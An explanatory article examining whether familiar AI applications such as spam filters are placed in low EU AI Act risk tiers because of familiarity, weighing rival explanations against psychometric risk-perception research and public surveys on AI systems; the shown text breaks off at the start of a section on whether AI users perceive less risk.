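# Why familiar AI applications are classified as low risk

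## How risk tiers work and what the familiarity explanation claims

Many laws on artificial intelligence sort AI systems into risk tiers, which are legal categories that determine what duties apply to a system. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. *AI Act enters into force* (2024), published by the European Commission that day, lists spam filters and AI-enabled video games as minimal-risk systems, which face no obligation under the Act. It lists AI systems for recruitment, such as software that ranks job applicants, as high-risk systems, which must meet strict requirements on data quality, risk mitigation and human oversight.

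A spam filter decides which messages a person will see, and software that ranks job applicants decides, in practice, which CVs a recruiter will see. Both can use the same statistical technique, yet they fall into different risk tiers. The obvious explanation is that a lost email usually matters less than a lost job. But spam filters have also been in use for more than twenty years, and hardly anyone now thinks of them as AI that could do damage. The familiarity explanation is the hypothesis that lawmakers place applications like spam filters in low tiers because the applications are familiar, not because they do little harm. It has four serious rivals.

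### How the Act assigns a tier

The Act bans practices in its highest risk tier. The European Commission's policy page on the law, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

The high-risk tier comes below the bans. The European Commission's *Article 6*, the Act's classification rule, sets out two routes into it. The first route concerns product safety. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by an EU product law listed in Annex I, and that law requires a third party to assess the product before it goes on sale. AI in robot-assisted surgery can qualify as high-risk this way.

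The other route is the high-risk list in Annex III of the Act, which names particular uses in each of eight areas, such as education and employment. The list includes software that scores exams, sorts CVs or assesses credit. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* says lawmakers assessed these uses as posing significant risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task or a task preparatory to an assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Draft guidance from the European Commission considers software that ranks jobseekers for an employment agency, whose caseworkers may rely on it heavily to get through large numbers of applications. The software stays high-risk because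 its recommendations directly affect which candidates the agency refers to employers.

A system's purpose therefore matters more than how it works. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* start with two preliminary points, whether the software meets the law's definition of an AI system and what purpose its provider intends it for. Legally, spam filters and applicant ranking are treated differently because the list includes recruitment but not email filtering. Article 6 does not explain why the list includes some uses and not others.

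Some systems carry transparency duties. Chatbots must be identified to users as machines, and certain AI-generated content must carry a label. Everything else is minimal risk and has no duties under the tiers. When the Commission prepared its proposal, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would be minimal risk. The high-risk duties have not started. After a 2026 amendment, they begin in December 2027 for listed uses and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

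### Why the pyramid misleads

EU institutions usually draw this scheme as a pyramid with four levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* page puts video games and spam filters at the base and describes such systems as "not regulated or affected" by the law. Most of the legal literature has adopted the pyramid. Gasiola, one of a few critics, argues in *Rebuilding the pyramid* (2025) that it misdescribes the Act in several places.

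The "limited risk" level consists of transparency duties, which apply to any system that meets their conditions, including a high-risk one. A chatbot that interviews job applicants can therefore carry both sets of duties. Each transparency duty also applies separately, so a system that talks to people but generates no synthetic images has to follow only the transparency rule on talking to people. Gasiola therefore considers these duties a parallel regime rather than a level of risk. "Transparency tier" is still a convenient term, provided it is understood that a system can be in that tier and another one as well.

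The Act also contains a risk level that the pyramid omits. A provider who uses the Article 6(3) exemption must document why the system is harmless and register it in an EU database. Minimal-risk systems carry no such duties, so the exempted system fits neither that tier nor the high-risk one. Gasiola calls its level "non-high-risk". Exceptions to the bans create a similar gap. The Act allows emotion recognition at work for medical or safety reasons but does not spell out which level the permitted system falls into. Gasiola would classify it as high-risk, since its dangers remain and it is permitted only because of its benefits.

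The most important correction for the question of familiarity is that the Act never mentions a minimal-risk level and gives no criteria for one. The level consists of whatever the bans and the high-risk rules don't cover. If a system proves dangerous in practice but matches none of the banned or high-risk entries, the Act gives authorities no way to move that system to a higher level. Gasiola considers this a significant loophole. However, the Commission can amend the high-risk list and must review it every year, so a whole category of use can still move between levels.

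Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), accepts the four risk levels and defends the lowest on grounds of proportionality, arguing that the burden of rules for systems at that level would far outweigh the benefit and that regulators should save their effort for serious cases. That defence is sensible if these systems do little harm. But Teichmann describes them as posing "negligible or routine risks", and a routine risk is one that people are used to, which may still be large.

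In the EU, the minimal tier covers whatever the other tiers leave out, so lawmakers could put spam filters in it just by not listing them elsewhere. The familiarity explanation there is mostly that drafters looking for dangerous uses of AI may have overlooked the ones they were too used to to notice. This is harder to test, because the drafting record contains little trace of an entry that nobody proposed.

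### Four terms that are easy to confuse

*Hazard* is a system's capacity to cause harm, whatever people think of it. For example, a spam filter can hide an email from a hospital. *Risk* also includes likelihood. The Act defines it as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity (*Article 3*, in the online copy of the law kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit). The definition does not include how long a system has been in use.

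*Perceived risk* is how risky people judge something to be when asked. *Familiarity* is how long and how widely something has been in use, and how well people feel they know it. These components don't always occur together. For example, hundreds of millions of people use recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or product to show, but few could explain how one works.

The familiarity explanation is a series of claims, each depending on the one before. Long and widespread use makes an application feel familiar, so people perceive less risk in it even when the hazard has not changed. Lawmakers share this perception, or respond to voters who do, and place the application in a lower tier than an equally harmful new one. The explanation fails if any of these claims is false. Evidence that familiar things seem safer, for example, would not show that drafters acted on that impression,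 because they also consider impact assessments and hear from legal services and lobbyists.

### Familiar in what respect?

A technique, an application or a regulated sector can be familiar. Logistic regression is a familiar technique that turns a weighted sum of facts about a case into a probability, and it has been a standard tool of statistics for many decades. Spam filtering is a familiar application. Medical devices are a familiar sector, with its own regulators, standards and testing bodies.

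A system's application, technique and sector can differ in how familiar they are. A bank that replaces its logistic regression with a neural network keeps an old application but changes the technique. A hospital that buys software to predict which patients will deteriorate may introduce a new application that uses an old technique in an old sector. Anyone who calls such a system "familiar" has to specify which of the three they mean.

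The choice matters because the AI Act treats familiar sectors, techniques and applications differently. A familiar sector tends to put a system in a higher risk tier. Under the product-safety route, for example, AI in a medical device can be high-risk precisely because established law already requires outside assessment of the device. Among familiar techniques, the Act covers expert systems, which apply rules written by human specialists and are among the oldest forms of AI, but it exempts some other long-used methods. The familiarity explanation is therefore most promising for applications, but it does not always hold there either. Credit scoring is on the high-risk list, although lenders have scored borrowers by formula since the middle of the twentieth century.

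### Five explanations of a low tier

The simplest explanation is that these applications pose little hazard. In the official account, lawmakers looked for uses that could seriously hurt people, found that most AI systems could not, and left those systems alone. Teichmann's proportionality argument depends on this account. The explanation can hold even if lawmakers misjudged some harms, as long as they based the classifications on their estimates of harm.

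The explanation under test is that lawmakers classify applications as low risk partly because they seem familiar. If the same application, with the same capacity for harm, had first appeared the year before the law, lawmakers would have put it in a higher risk tier. Spam filters are both familiar and low in hazard, so either familiarity or low hazard can explain their classification. The two explanations give different results only for applications that are familiar but harmful, or unfamiliar but harmless.

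A third possibility is incumbency, the advantage that established industries, products and regulators have when new rules are written. Firms that already sell a product have customers, trade associations and money for lobbying, which the makers of a product that does not yet exist lack. On this account, an old application is treated leniently because somebody defends it, and lawmakers might give way even if they find it quite alarming.

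Coverage by existing law can explain lighter regulation without assuming bias or pressure. If another statute already deals with a harm, a second set of duties adds cost and little protection. The recitals of the 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), give this reasoning explicitly. Where a product law gives equivalent protection, the Commission may limit the matching duties under the AI Act. For products in Section B of Annex I, the sector's own law applies, and the AI Act for most purposes does not apply directly. Existing law can therefore reduce the duties on a system even when it raises the system's tier through the product-safety route.

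Finally, lawmakers may copy an earlier scheme. In October 2019 Germany's Data Ethics Commission recommended a pyramid for algorithmic systems with five levels, from negligible to untenable potential for harm. Gasiola notes that the European Commission's impact assessment mentions this scheme and that a supporting study reproduces the pyramid in full, although the European Commission never credits it as the source. Even if the European Commission borrowed the pyramid's structure, it may not have borrowed its decisions about particular applications. Copying also can't explain why the first country put an application in a particular tier.

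Two applications help distinguish the five. One is a large online platform's recommender system, assumed for the sake of argument to be old and harmful. The other is a new tool that turns a child's drawing into a short cartoon, assumed to be harmless.

| Explanation | Old and harmful: platform recommender | New and harmless: drawing-to-cartoon tool |
|---|---|---|
| Low hazard | High tier | Minimal tier |
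| Perceived familiarity | Low tier, despite the harm | Higher tier than its harm warrants |
| Incumbency | Low tier, if the industry defends it | No defenders, so more exposed to duties |
| Coverage by existing law | Low tier if another law deals with the harm, otherwise high | Minimal tier, since there is no harm left to cover |
| Copying | Whatever tier the earlier law gave it | The earlier law's tier, or its default if the tool is newer than that law |

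SCL's *European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force*, a legal news report, lists recommenders beside spam filters as minimal risk. This single example of an old application in a low tier is very weak evidence for the familiarity explanation, because incumbency explains it equally well and coverage by existing law explains it better than either. The EU's Digital Services Act already obliges very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, and the 2026 amendment makes those assessments the first point of entry for examining AI embedded in such platforms.

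The cartoon tool would probably have to label its output as artificial, while a spam filter has no such duty. Supporters of the familiarity explanation can cite this difference, but supporters of the low-hazard explanation can reply that the duty is meant to prevent deception, and that lawmakers writing general rules cannot separate harmless generators from harmful ones in advance. Credit scoring is harder for the familiarity explanation to account for. It is in the high-risk tier even though it is old, banks are well able to defend it, and many laws already cover lending.

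Age is hard to separate from other factors, because an application that has existed for thirty years usually has an industry built around it and some law that covers it. A simple correlation between age and low tiers would therefore fit at least three of the five explanations.

### When familiarity is a good reason

Older systems also tend to have longer track records, so leniency towards familiar systems is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose each use of a system has an independent probability *p* of causing serious harm. The chance of seeing no harm in *n* uses is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *n* uses have passed without harm, one can be 95% confident that *p* is below the value at which this chance falls to 5%, roughly 3/*n*. After 30 harmless uses, *p* could still be as high as one in ten, but after 3,000 it is unlikely to be above one in a thousand. A lawmaker who worries less about a system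 with the longer record is therefore responding to evidence as well as familiarity.

The inference holds only if people can notice the harm and the system has stayed much the same. Spam filters and applicant ranking differ most on the first condition. Someone who misses an expected email can look in the spam folder, but a rejected applicant rarely learns what the software did. Thousands of unfair rejections can therefore pass without a complaint, and a clean record then shows mainly that nobody was recording the harm. On the second condition, the name "spam filter" has covered several quite different technologies, so the safety record of a word list from the 1990s is weak evidence about a filter built on a language model.

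Under Article 6, the Commission may widen the conditions for leaving the high-risk tier only where there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that the systems concerned pose no significant risk. Long use could help supply that evidence but would not be enough on its own.

The familiarity explanation has an innocent version and a critical one. Both predict low tiers for old applications with clean records, but they differ on old applications with bad records or none. If lawmakers were learning from experience, those applications should have lost their advantage over newer ones.

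## Psychological studies of familiar and unfamiliar hazards

The familiarity explanation begins with the psychological claim that people see less risk in something they have long lived with, even when its hazard has not changed. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a plausible mechanism, in which a careless driver makes trip after trip without an accident and takes this as evidence of skill. The paper puts the chance of a fatal accident at about one in 3.5 million per trip, which is easy to ignore but adds up to about one in a hundred over fifty years of driving.

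Psychologists have been asking since the 1970s which activities and technologies people find risky, and why. Their results support the claim only in part.

### How the psychometric method works

In 1978, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues published a study that became a model for later research. They gave a list of 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, surgery, food colouring and nuclear power, to 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands in Oregon. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study 35 years later and describe the original procedure in detail in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016).

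Some participants ranked the items by the risk of dying from each, gave the least risky one a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as risky. Others scored the items' benefits to society in the same way. Everyone then decided whether the present risk of each item was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be.

Finally, participants rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine traits: how voluntarily people take the risk, how soon the harm comes, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well science understands it, how far skill can prevent harm, how new the risk is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, how much people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal. The newness scale, which runs from "new and novel" to "old and familiar", is the closest these studies come to measuring familiarity, though it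 measures how old a risk is better than how well people feel they know it.

The researchers averaged each rating over the participants. Many of these averages are correlated. For example, when people consider a risk voluntary, they usually also consider it controllable and well known. Factor analysis is a method for finding a few underlying dimensions, or factors, that would reproduce such correlations. Each trait has a loading on each factor, a number between −1 and 1 that shows how strongly the two are correlated and in which direction.

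In a 1978 study, two factors, now usually called unknown risk and dread risk, accounted for 80% of the variation in how people rated hazards. In absolute value, newness loaded at 0.87 on unknown risk and only 0.14 on dread risk, while the likelihood of death loaded at 0.11 on unknown risk and 0.91 on dread risk. People therefore judged a hazard's newness largely separately from its deadliness.

### Familiar things that people find risky

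Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale. *Rating the Risks*, which Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein published in 1979, contrasts it with X-rays, another radiation technology, which people found more familiar, less dreadful and less risky. That pair fits the familiarity explanation very well. The rest of the list fits it badly. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, give the full rankings of the 30 items, in which 1 is the riskiest. Some of them are as follows:

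| Item | League of Women Voters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 2 |
| Alcoholic drinks | 6 | 3 |
| X-rays | 22 | 7 |
| Food preservatives | 25 | 14 |
| Vaccinations | 30 | 25 |

Cars, cigarettes and alcohol are very familiar, yet all three rank near the top for perceived risk. Slovic and colleagues pooled the answers of 95 laypeople (League of Women Voters members and their spouses, students, and members of a business club) and correlated each trait with perceived risk across the 30 items. The correlation was 0.71 for likelihood of death and 0.68 for dread, but practically zero (0.05) for familiarity. Fischhoff and colleagues had found the same 0.05 correlation for newness in 1978.

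This does not quite refute the claim, which is about equally hazardous things. Cars are familiar, but they also kill many people. If the old activities on the list are the deadlier ones, a real tendency to judge their risks leniently might not show up in the raw correlation.

### Dread, newness and the wish for regulation

Risk tiers correspond more closely to what people want regulated than to what they find risky. Slovic and colleagues identify dread as the most important factor in people's demand for regulation. The higher an item's dread score, the more people want its risk reduced and the stricter the legal regulation they want. Slovic repeated the finding in a 1987 article in *Science*. Unknown risk has no comparable effect. Microwave ovens and water chlorination counted as unknown but not dreadful.

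This is the most serious problem that the psychological evidence raises for a simple version of the familiarity explanation. If the public's desire for strict rules depends on dread, people should want such rules for an old application they still dread but not for a new one that frightens nobody.

Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, come closer to isolating the role of newness. They reanalysed the average ratings that 175 people had given to 90 items, leaving out six that are dangerous by nature, such as warfare and terrorism. They used regression to estimate how much each trait matters when the others stay the same. On its own, newness predicted higher dread and perceived risk, with standardised coefficients of 0.42 and 0.23. Once the model also included expected deaths, effects on future generations, catastrophic potential and several other traits, the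 coefficient for newness fell to 0.09 for dread and almost zero for perceived risk.

That drop has two possible explanations. New technologies may happen to be the ones with catastrophic potential and long-term effects, in which case newness itself contributes nothing. Or people may imagine catastrophes and harm to their grandchildren *because* a technology is new and they can't rule such things out. In that case, newness does affect perceived risk through the other traits, and holding those traits constant hides the effect. Regression on one set of ratings cannot distinguish between these explanations, but an experiment could, by describing the same technology to some people as old and to others as new.

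The dread scale runs from risks that people "have learned to live with" to risks that they dread "on the level of a gut reaction". Learning to live with a risk is a large part of being familiar with it, so a low dread score may partly measure familiarity.

The 1978 loadings show roughly how much dread and newness overlapped. When two factors are independent, the correlation they imply between two traits is the product of the traits' loadings on the first factor plus the product of their loadings on the second. Dread loaded at 0.67 on the unknown factor and 0.60 on the dread factor. Newness, scored so that higher means older, loaded at −0.87 on the unknown factor and 0.14 on the dread factor. The implied correlation is (−0.87 × 0.67) + (0.14 × 0.60), or about −0.5, so participants in 1978 dreaded older risks noticeably less. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's 2013 data, the correlation is only −0.19,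 which is too weak to be reliable with 30 items.

Unfamiliarity matters much more in how people react to accidents. Slovic and colleagues asked 78 students how far an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning of similar or worse accidents in the future. This warning value correlated 0.71 with the unknown factor and 0.58 with dread. In a smaller study, 21 women rated ten imaginary accidents. Their worry, and the effort they wanted to put into preventing another accident, depended on what the accident revealed about the danger and not on how many people it killed. For example, a bus that skids on ice and kills 27 people reveals little, because everyone knows about ice, while a steering failure that kills three people in a new model of car casts doubt on every car of that model.

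The accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979 killed nobody at the time but led to stricter regulation of the whole industry. By contrast, people learn nothing alarming from each new case of harm from a familiar technology, so it could keep its lenient treatment. This supports the familiarity explanation better than any of the correlations with perceived risk, although it applies more to rule changes after an accident than to the first sorting into tiers.

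### When a technology becomes ordinary

Comparing different technologies at one moment is an indirect way to study familiarity. Following the same technologies as people get used to them would be better, and the replication by Fox-Glassman and Weber comes close to this. In August 2013, they asked the original questions of American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept 75 workers' answers.

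The order of perceived risk had barely changed since 1978, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the two studies. Yet participants now rated the 30 items as considerably older and more familiar, with the average on the seven-point scale rising from 4.41 to 5.33. They also rated the risks as better known to science and to the people exposed. Average dread was almost the same, at 2.85 in 1978 and 2.84 in 2013.

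Nuclear power is the clearest example of a hazard that became more familiar without seeming safe. In 1978 it was an outlier on both factors, dread and unknown risk. By 2013 it had dropped to tenth of the 30 items on unknown risk, but it still had the highest dread rating and came second for perceived risk, behind handguns. Vaccinations rose on both factors, although their perceived risk remained low. People dreaded commercial aviation much less than in 1978, but flying had also become safer.

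Participants thought that the item should be safer in half of all judgments in 1978 but in only about a quarter in 2013, a change that favours the familiarity explanation. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest growing familiarity as one cause, along with a real fall in many of the risks. For instance, smoking rates had almost halved, and Congress had tightened the rules on pesticides. The League members, whom the 1978 team described as liberal and environmentally minded, may also have been stricter from the start than the online sample.

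The replication's regressions give conflicting evidence about the familiarity explanation. With all nine traits in the model, each step towards "new" on the scale raised perceived risk by 14.4 points, while dread and deadliness had no significant effect. Taken alone, this result supports the familiarity explanation. But in the same model, counterintuitively, perceived risk was higher for more controllable activities, and the effects of nine overlapping traits are hard to separate with only 30 items. When Fox-Glassman and Weber used the two factors instead, perceived risk rose with dread and fell as items became more unknown, the opposite of what the familiarity explanation predicts. The coefficient for newness is therefore weak evidence for that explanation.

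The replication also casts doubt on whether perceived risk leads people to demand rules. In 1978 people tended to want the largest reductions in risk for the items they found riskiest, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups. In 2013 the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, and neither was statistically significant. However, it would be unwise to conclude that the link has disappeared, because the detailed figures are odd. The participants who had judged risk apparently wanted skiing to be twelve times safer but found handguns and smoking acceptable as they were.

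### Benefits in disguise

People tend to see less risk in things that benefit them. In Gregory and Mendelsohn's regressions, a one standard deviation increase in the pleasure people get from an item was associated with a decrease of 0.37 standard deviations in dread and 0.19 in perceived risk. Economic benefits had a similar but smaller effect. Participants were supposed to rate danger alone, but Gregory and Mendelsohn conclude that the ratings were closer to net ratings, with part of the benefit already offsetting the risk.

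However, neither the 1978 study nor the replication found any significant relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit across the 30 items. Those studies measured perceived benefits to society as a whole and compared raw scores, while Gregory and Mendelsohn separated personal from economic benefits and held other traits constant. Slovic and colleagues describe a study by Tiemann and Tiemann (1983) that found several types of respondent. "Polarised" respondents saw beneficial activities as safe and useless ones as dangerous, whereas others readily rated an activity as both risky and highly beneficial.

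It is hard to tell whether things seem safe because they are familiar or because they are useful. People stop using things that don't help them, so anything that has lasted for decades probably has satisfied users. A spam filter may seem harmless because it is old, or because it saves its users trouble every day. To separate these explanations, a study would have to include old things that people find useless and new things they already value.

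### What averages hide

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, a persistent critic of this research, argues in *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* (1996) that the method looks powerful only because researchers average the ratings before they analyse them. He finds that the model explains only about 20% of the variation in individuals' ratings of perceived risk. Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* gives the same figure for perceived risk, and perhaps 15% for how much people want a risk reduced.

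A made-up example shows how large the effect of averaging can be. Suppose the true average ratings of dread and perceived risk correlate at 0.8 across a set of technologies, and individual quirks add random variation to both ratings, with three times the variance of the real differences between technologies. One person's ratings would then correlate at only 0.8/(1 + 3), or 0.2. Averaging 75 people's ratings mostly cancels out the quirks, and the correlation rises to 0.8/(1 + 3/75), or about 0.77. Averaging alone therefore raises the share of variation explained from 4% to 59%.

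Slovic and colleagues had already checked this on their own data. When they compared different people's ratings of each item, the average correlation with perceived risk was 0.19 for dread, 0.26 for the likelihood of death and −0.09 for familiarity. They called the support for their theory modest and noted that careless answers and differences in how people used the scales would weaken any such result.

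A later reply, *Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm* (2007), accepts that averaging inflates the fit but points out that the criticism mixes two changes. Most studies that stopped averaging also stopped asking why people find some technologies riskier than others, and asked instead why some people see more risk than others. Either change could explain the weaker results. A follow-up, *Participant-focused analysis* (2008), reports that the classic factors explain individual ratings better than researchers had thought.

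A law that sets risk tiers has to rank uses rather than citizens, so the relevant comparison is between technologies. Sjöberg's objection is therefore less serious here than it would be for a theory of individual fear, but it still means that a correlation between averages is a poor guide to what any single official thinks.

Sjöberg also disputes what the traits measure. Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, rejects the common view that the public dislikes technology because it is new and dreadful. *Perceived risk and tampering with nature* (Sjöberg, 2000) reports two earlier studies, one on nuclear waste and one on a disaster like Chernobyl. In these studies, a sense of interfering with nature predicted perceived risk much better than the classic traits did, and accounted for most or all of their predictive power. If that holds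 more widely, newness matters even less than the psychometric studies suggest, and dread also matters less.

### From the public to the people who write laws

Experts in the 1970s studies rated risk quite differently from laypeople. Their ratings followed estimated annual deaths so closely that the researchers inferred that experts saw risk and annual deaths as the same thing. *Rating the Risks* reports that the experts' ratings were unrelated to any of the nine traits. Laypeople also thought about disasters. Almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to cause more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, while the official reactor safety study estimated 3,300 immediate deaths in the worst credible accident. Sjöberg doubts that experts are as objective as this contrast suggests.

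*Laws of Fear* (2005), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, offers an account of how the public's judgments about risk become law. It starts from the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against possible harms before they are proven. Sunstein argues that the principle, taken literally, gives no guidance, because both acting and doing nothing carry risks. It seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They feel a new danger as a loss compared with the present, but take the dangers they already live with for granted. Politicians who respond to voters then take precautions against new dangers and not old ones.

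Sunstein also relies on the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Slovic and colleagues describe how scientists who publicly raised the remote risks of recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from different organisms, were first praised for their responsibility, but the public debate then made hypothetical dangers seem real. Discussion alone had made a new risk seem larger, and people rarely hold public debates about the risks of things they already own.

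The account is plausible, but the psychometric studies cannot confirm its last step, because their participants were citizens, students and technical experts, not people drafting laws. Slovic and colleagues listed legislators among the groups that researchers still needed to survey. Drafters might share the public's fears, respond to those fears without sharing them, or think more like the experts. Counting deaths, as the experts tended to do, would not help drafters much with AI, because it misses harms such as the wrongful rejection of a job applicant.

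*Facts vs. Fears* also describes an experiment that may be more relevant to drafters than any of the risk ratings. The researchers showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, with a last category for all other problems. Some people saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. They should have raised their estimate for "other problems" from about 8% to 47% to account for the missing branches, but they only doubled it. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. Drafters who list dangerous AI uses and leave everything else in the minimal tier could make the same mistake. But the mechanics knew the missing faults very well, and overlooked them because the diagram left them out.

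## Surveys and classification studies on AI applications

In the classic studies of perceived risk, researchers asked people about nuclear power, cars and food colouring. Researchers have since asked similar questions about AI applications, including the uses that the AI Act lists. Their surveys show whether the public's view of risk roughly matches the Act's risk tiers, and whether people who know or use AI see less risk in it. In a few smaller studies, participants assigned the tiers themselves.

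### How the public rates 48 systems

Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues (2026) surveyed adults in Germany, France, Spain and the United States for *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, which offers the most direct comparison with the Act. They report 1,421 participants in the abstract and analyze 1,413 after exclusions.

The team started from 158 possible applications. Its legal scholars assigned each one to a risk tier using the method Gasiola proposed in *Rebuilding the pyramid*, and dropped the unclear cases. That left 12 minimal-risk systems (e.g. recommending films, helping programmers write code), 26 high-risk ones (e.g. grading exams, assessing creditworthiness) and 10 prohibited ones (e.g. inferring pupils' emotions in class). Each participant saw four randomly chosen systems and rated the risk each posed to 13 rights and values, such as health, equality and the rule of law. The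 scale ran from 0 (no risk) through 3 (moderate) to 6 (extreme). Participants then said whether each system should be banned, regulated in some way or left unregulated.

Average ratings stayed near the middle of the scale. People saw the greatest risk to personal data (3.76) and the least to the environment (2.57). Ratings differed little between risk tiers. Compared with minimal-risk systems, prohibited systems scored at most 0.67 points higher (for liberty) and high-risk systems at most 0.45 points higher (for equality and fair trials). The difference between prohibited and high-risk systems was significant for only three of the 13 items (liberty, free expression and democracy) and stayed below 0.3 points.

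Cohen's *d* expresses such differences in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The largest value was 0.58, between prohibited and minimal-risk systems. The value was 0.39 between high-risk and minimal-risk systems, and 0.23 between prohibited and high-risk ones. The public's ordering therefore agrees with the law's. The gap between the top and bottom categories is medium by that convention, but far smaller than the legal gap, which runs from no duties to a ban.

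Opinions about regulation differed even less. The regressions that Lima and colleagues report imply the following shares:

| Tier under the Act | Ban | Regulate without a ban | Leave unregulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | 8.5% | 80.9% | 10.6% |
| High-risk | 13.6% | 80.2% | 6.2% |
| Prohibited | 17.6% | 77.0% | 5.4% |

Support for a ban reached about one in four respondents for a few prohibited systems, such as software that alters a person's face in a political advertisement. Perceived risk influenced these choices only a little. With the other ratings held constant, support for a ban rose 2.1 percentage points with each extra point of perceived risk to equality. Results were similar in all four countries.

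### Did lawmakers copy public opinion?

These results rule out the simplest version of the familiarity explanation, in which the tiers copy the public's perception of risk. The public rates almost everything as moderately risky, which gives lawmakers no reason to ban one system and leave another alone. It also doesn't share the law's premise that most AI needs no special rules. Similarly, in the Commission's 2020 consultation, only 39% of citizens wanted to limit mandatory requirements to high-risk systems.

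*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) also found little difference in how people rated a high-risk use of AI and one that is not high-risk. In June 2025, the researchers gave 488 Germans a story in which a tenant and a landlord each ask an AI tool for legal advice, fail to agree, and then have another AI tool settle the dispute without a human judge. The researchers class the settlement tool as high-risk under the Act, but not the advice tool. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks, averaging 3.29 for advice and 3.28 for settlement.

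The results from Lima and colleagues do not rule out the rest of the familiarity explanation. The researchers did not ask how familiar each system was, and lawmakers may see risks differently from survey respondents.

The survey may also have made the public look less discerning than it is. Few systems threaten all 13 rights. Exam-grading software, for example, may treat pupils unequally but is unlikely to injure them. Averaging the ratings for each right across a whole tier therefore dilutes whatever people think is the main danger of each system. Using each system's highest rating instead might separate the tiers better. Lima and colleagues suspect that the short descriptions led people to imagine several versions of a system and answer cautiously. They also described the prohibited practices neutrally, leaving out the harm that the Act requires for some of the bans to apply, because mentioning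 it would have pushed people towards a ban.

"Regulated in some way" is also a very broad option. Lima and colleagues treat it as equivalent to the high-risk tier, but someone who only wants a label on film recommendations would choose it too. Still, many people apparently do want more than a label, since participants rated ten of the Act's requirements as at least moderately important, with averages between 4.05 and 4.58 out of 6, and the system's tier hardly affected these ratings.

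Every description began with "An AI system intended to be used to", which is a problem for testing familiarity. If old software seems harmless partly because people no longer think of it as AI, calling it AI in the question removes the effect that the familiarity explanation predicts.

### Adding familiarity to the data

Lima and colleagues put their data and analysis scripts online, so a fairly cheap follow-up could supply the missing variable. A new group of people would rate how familiar each of the 48 applications is. The raters should be new because someone who has just called a system risky may be reluctant to call it familiar. Specialists would separately judge each system's hazard. Researchers could then estimate, across the 48 systems,

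perceived risk = *a* + *b* × familiarity + *c* × hazard.

A negative *b* would mean that people see less risk in a familiar system than in an equally hazardous unfamiliar one. A second regression that replaces perceived risk with the tier would test more directly whether familiar systems are placed in lower tiers than their hazard warrants.

The original survey collected about 118 sets of ratings per system, so each average is fairly precise. But with only 48 systems, a simple correlation weaker than about 0.28 would not be statistically significant. The sample also suits the second regression poorly, because the researchers chose the high-risk and prohibited systems from the Act's lists and came up with some of the minimal-risk ones from their own experience. The minimal-risk systems do not include spam filters.

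Familiarity would also have to be measured as of the years when lawmakers were writing the Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021. Coding chatbots are familiar now but barely existed then, so the date of an application's first commercial use would be a better measure than present impressions. By that measure, some of the 48 systems already appear to contradict the familiarity explanation. Coding chatbots and software that writes novels unaided were new or unheard of in 2021 but are minimal-risk, while long-established credit scoring is high-risk. However, the drafters could hardly have listed applications they had not imagined.

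In *Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society*, Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues (2024) first asked 224 Italian students which of 95 AI applications they had heard of. They then asked 399 people in the US and Britain to rate the risk and social value of 25 applications, most of them well known to the students. The researchers suggest that people found everyday tools, such as photo managers and product recommendations, more valuable than risky because these tools were familiar.

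The ratings are hard to believe. On five-point scales, political propaganda chatbots had the lowest risk rating (1.67) and the highest value rating (3.90), while automatic translation belonged to a group that averaged 3.45 for risk and 2.35 for value. The figures would make sense if the labels for risk and value had been swapped, but nothing in the paper confirms this. They also offer little support for the familiarity explanation. Most students knew of both translation (91.3%) and targeted advertising (97.8%), yet one falls on the riskier side and the other on the less risky side, whether or not the labels were swapped. At least 73% of the students had heard of each application that passed the first stage, so the study has few unfamiliar applications to compare with the familiar ones.

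### Do people who know or use AI see less risk?

Most other studies treat familiarity as a property of people. Their findings conflict on whether people who know more about AI, or use it more, see less risk in it.

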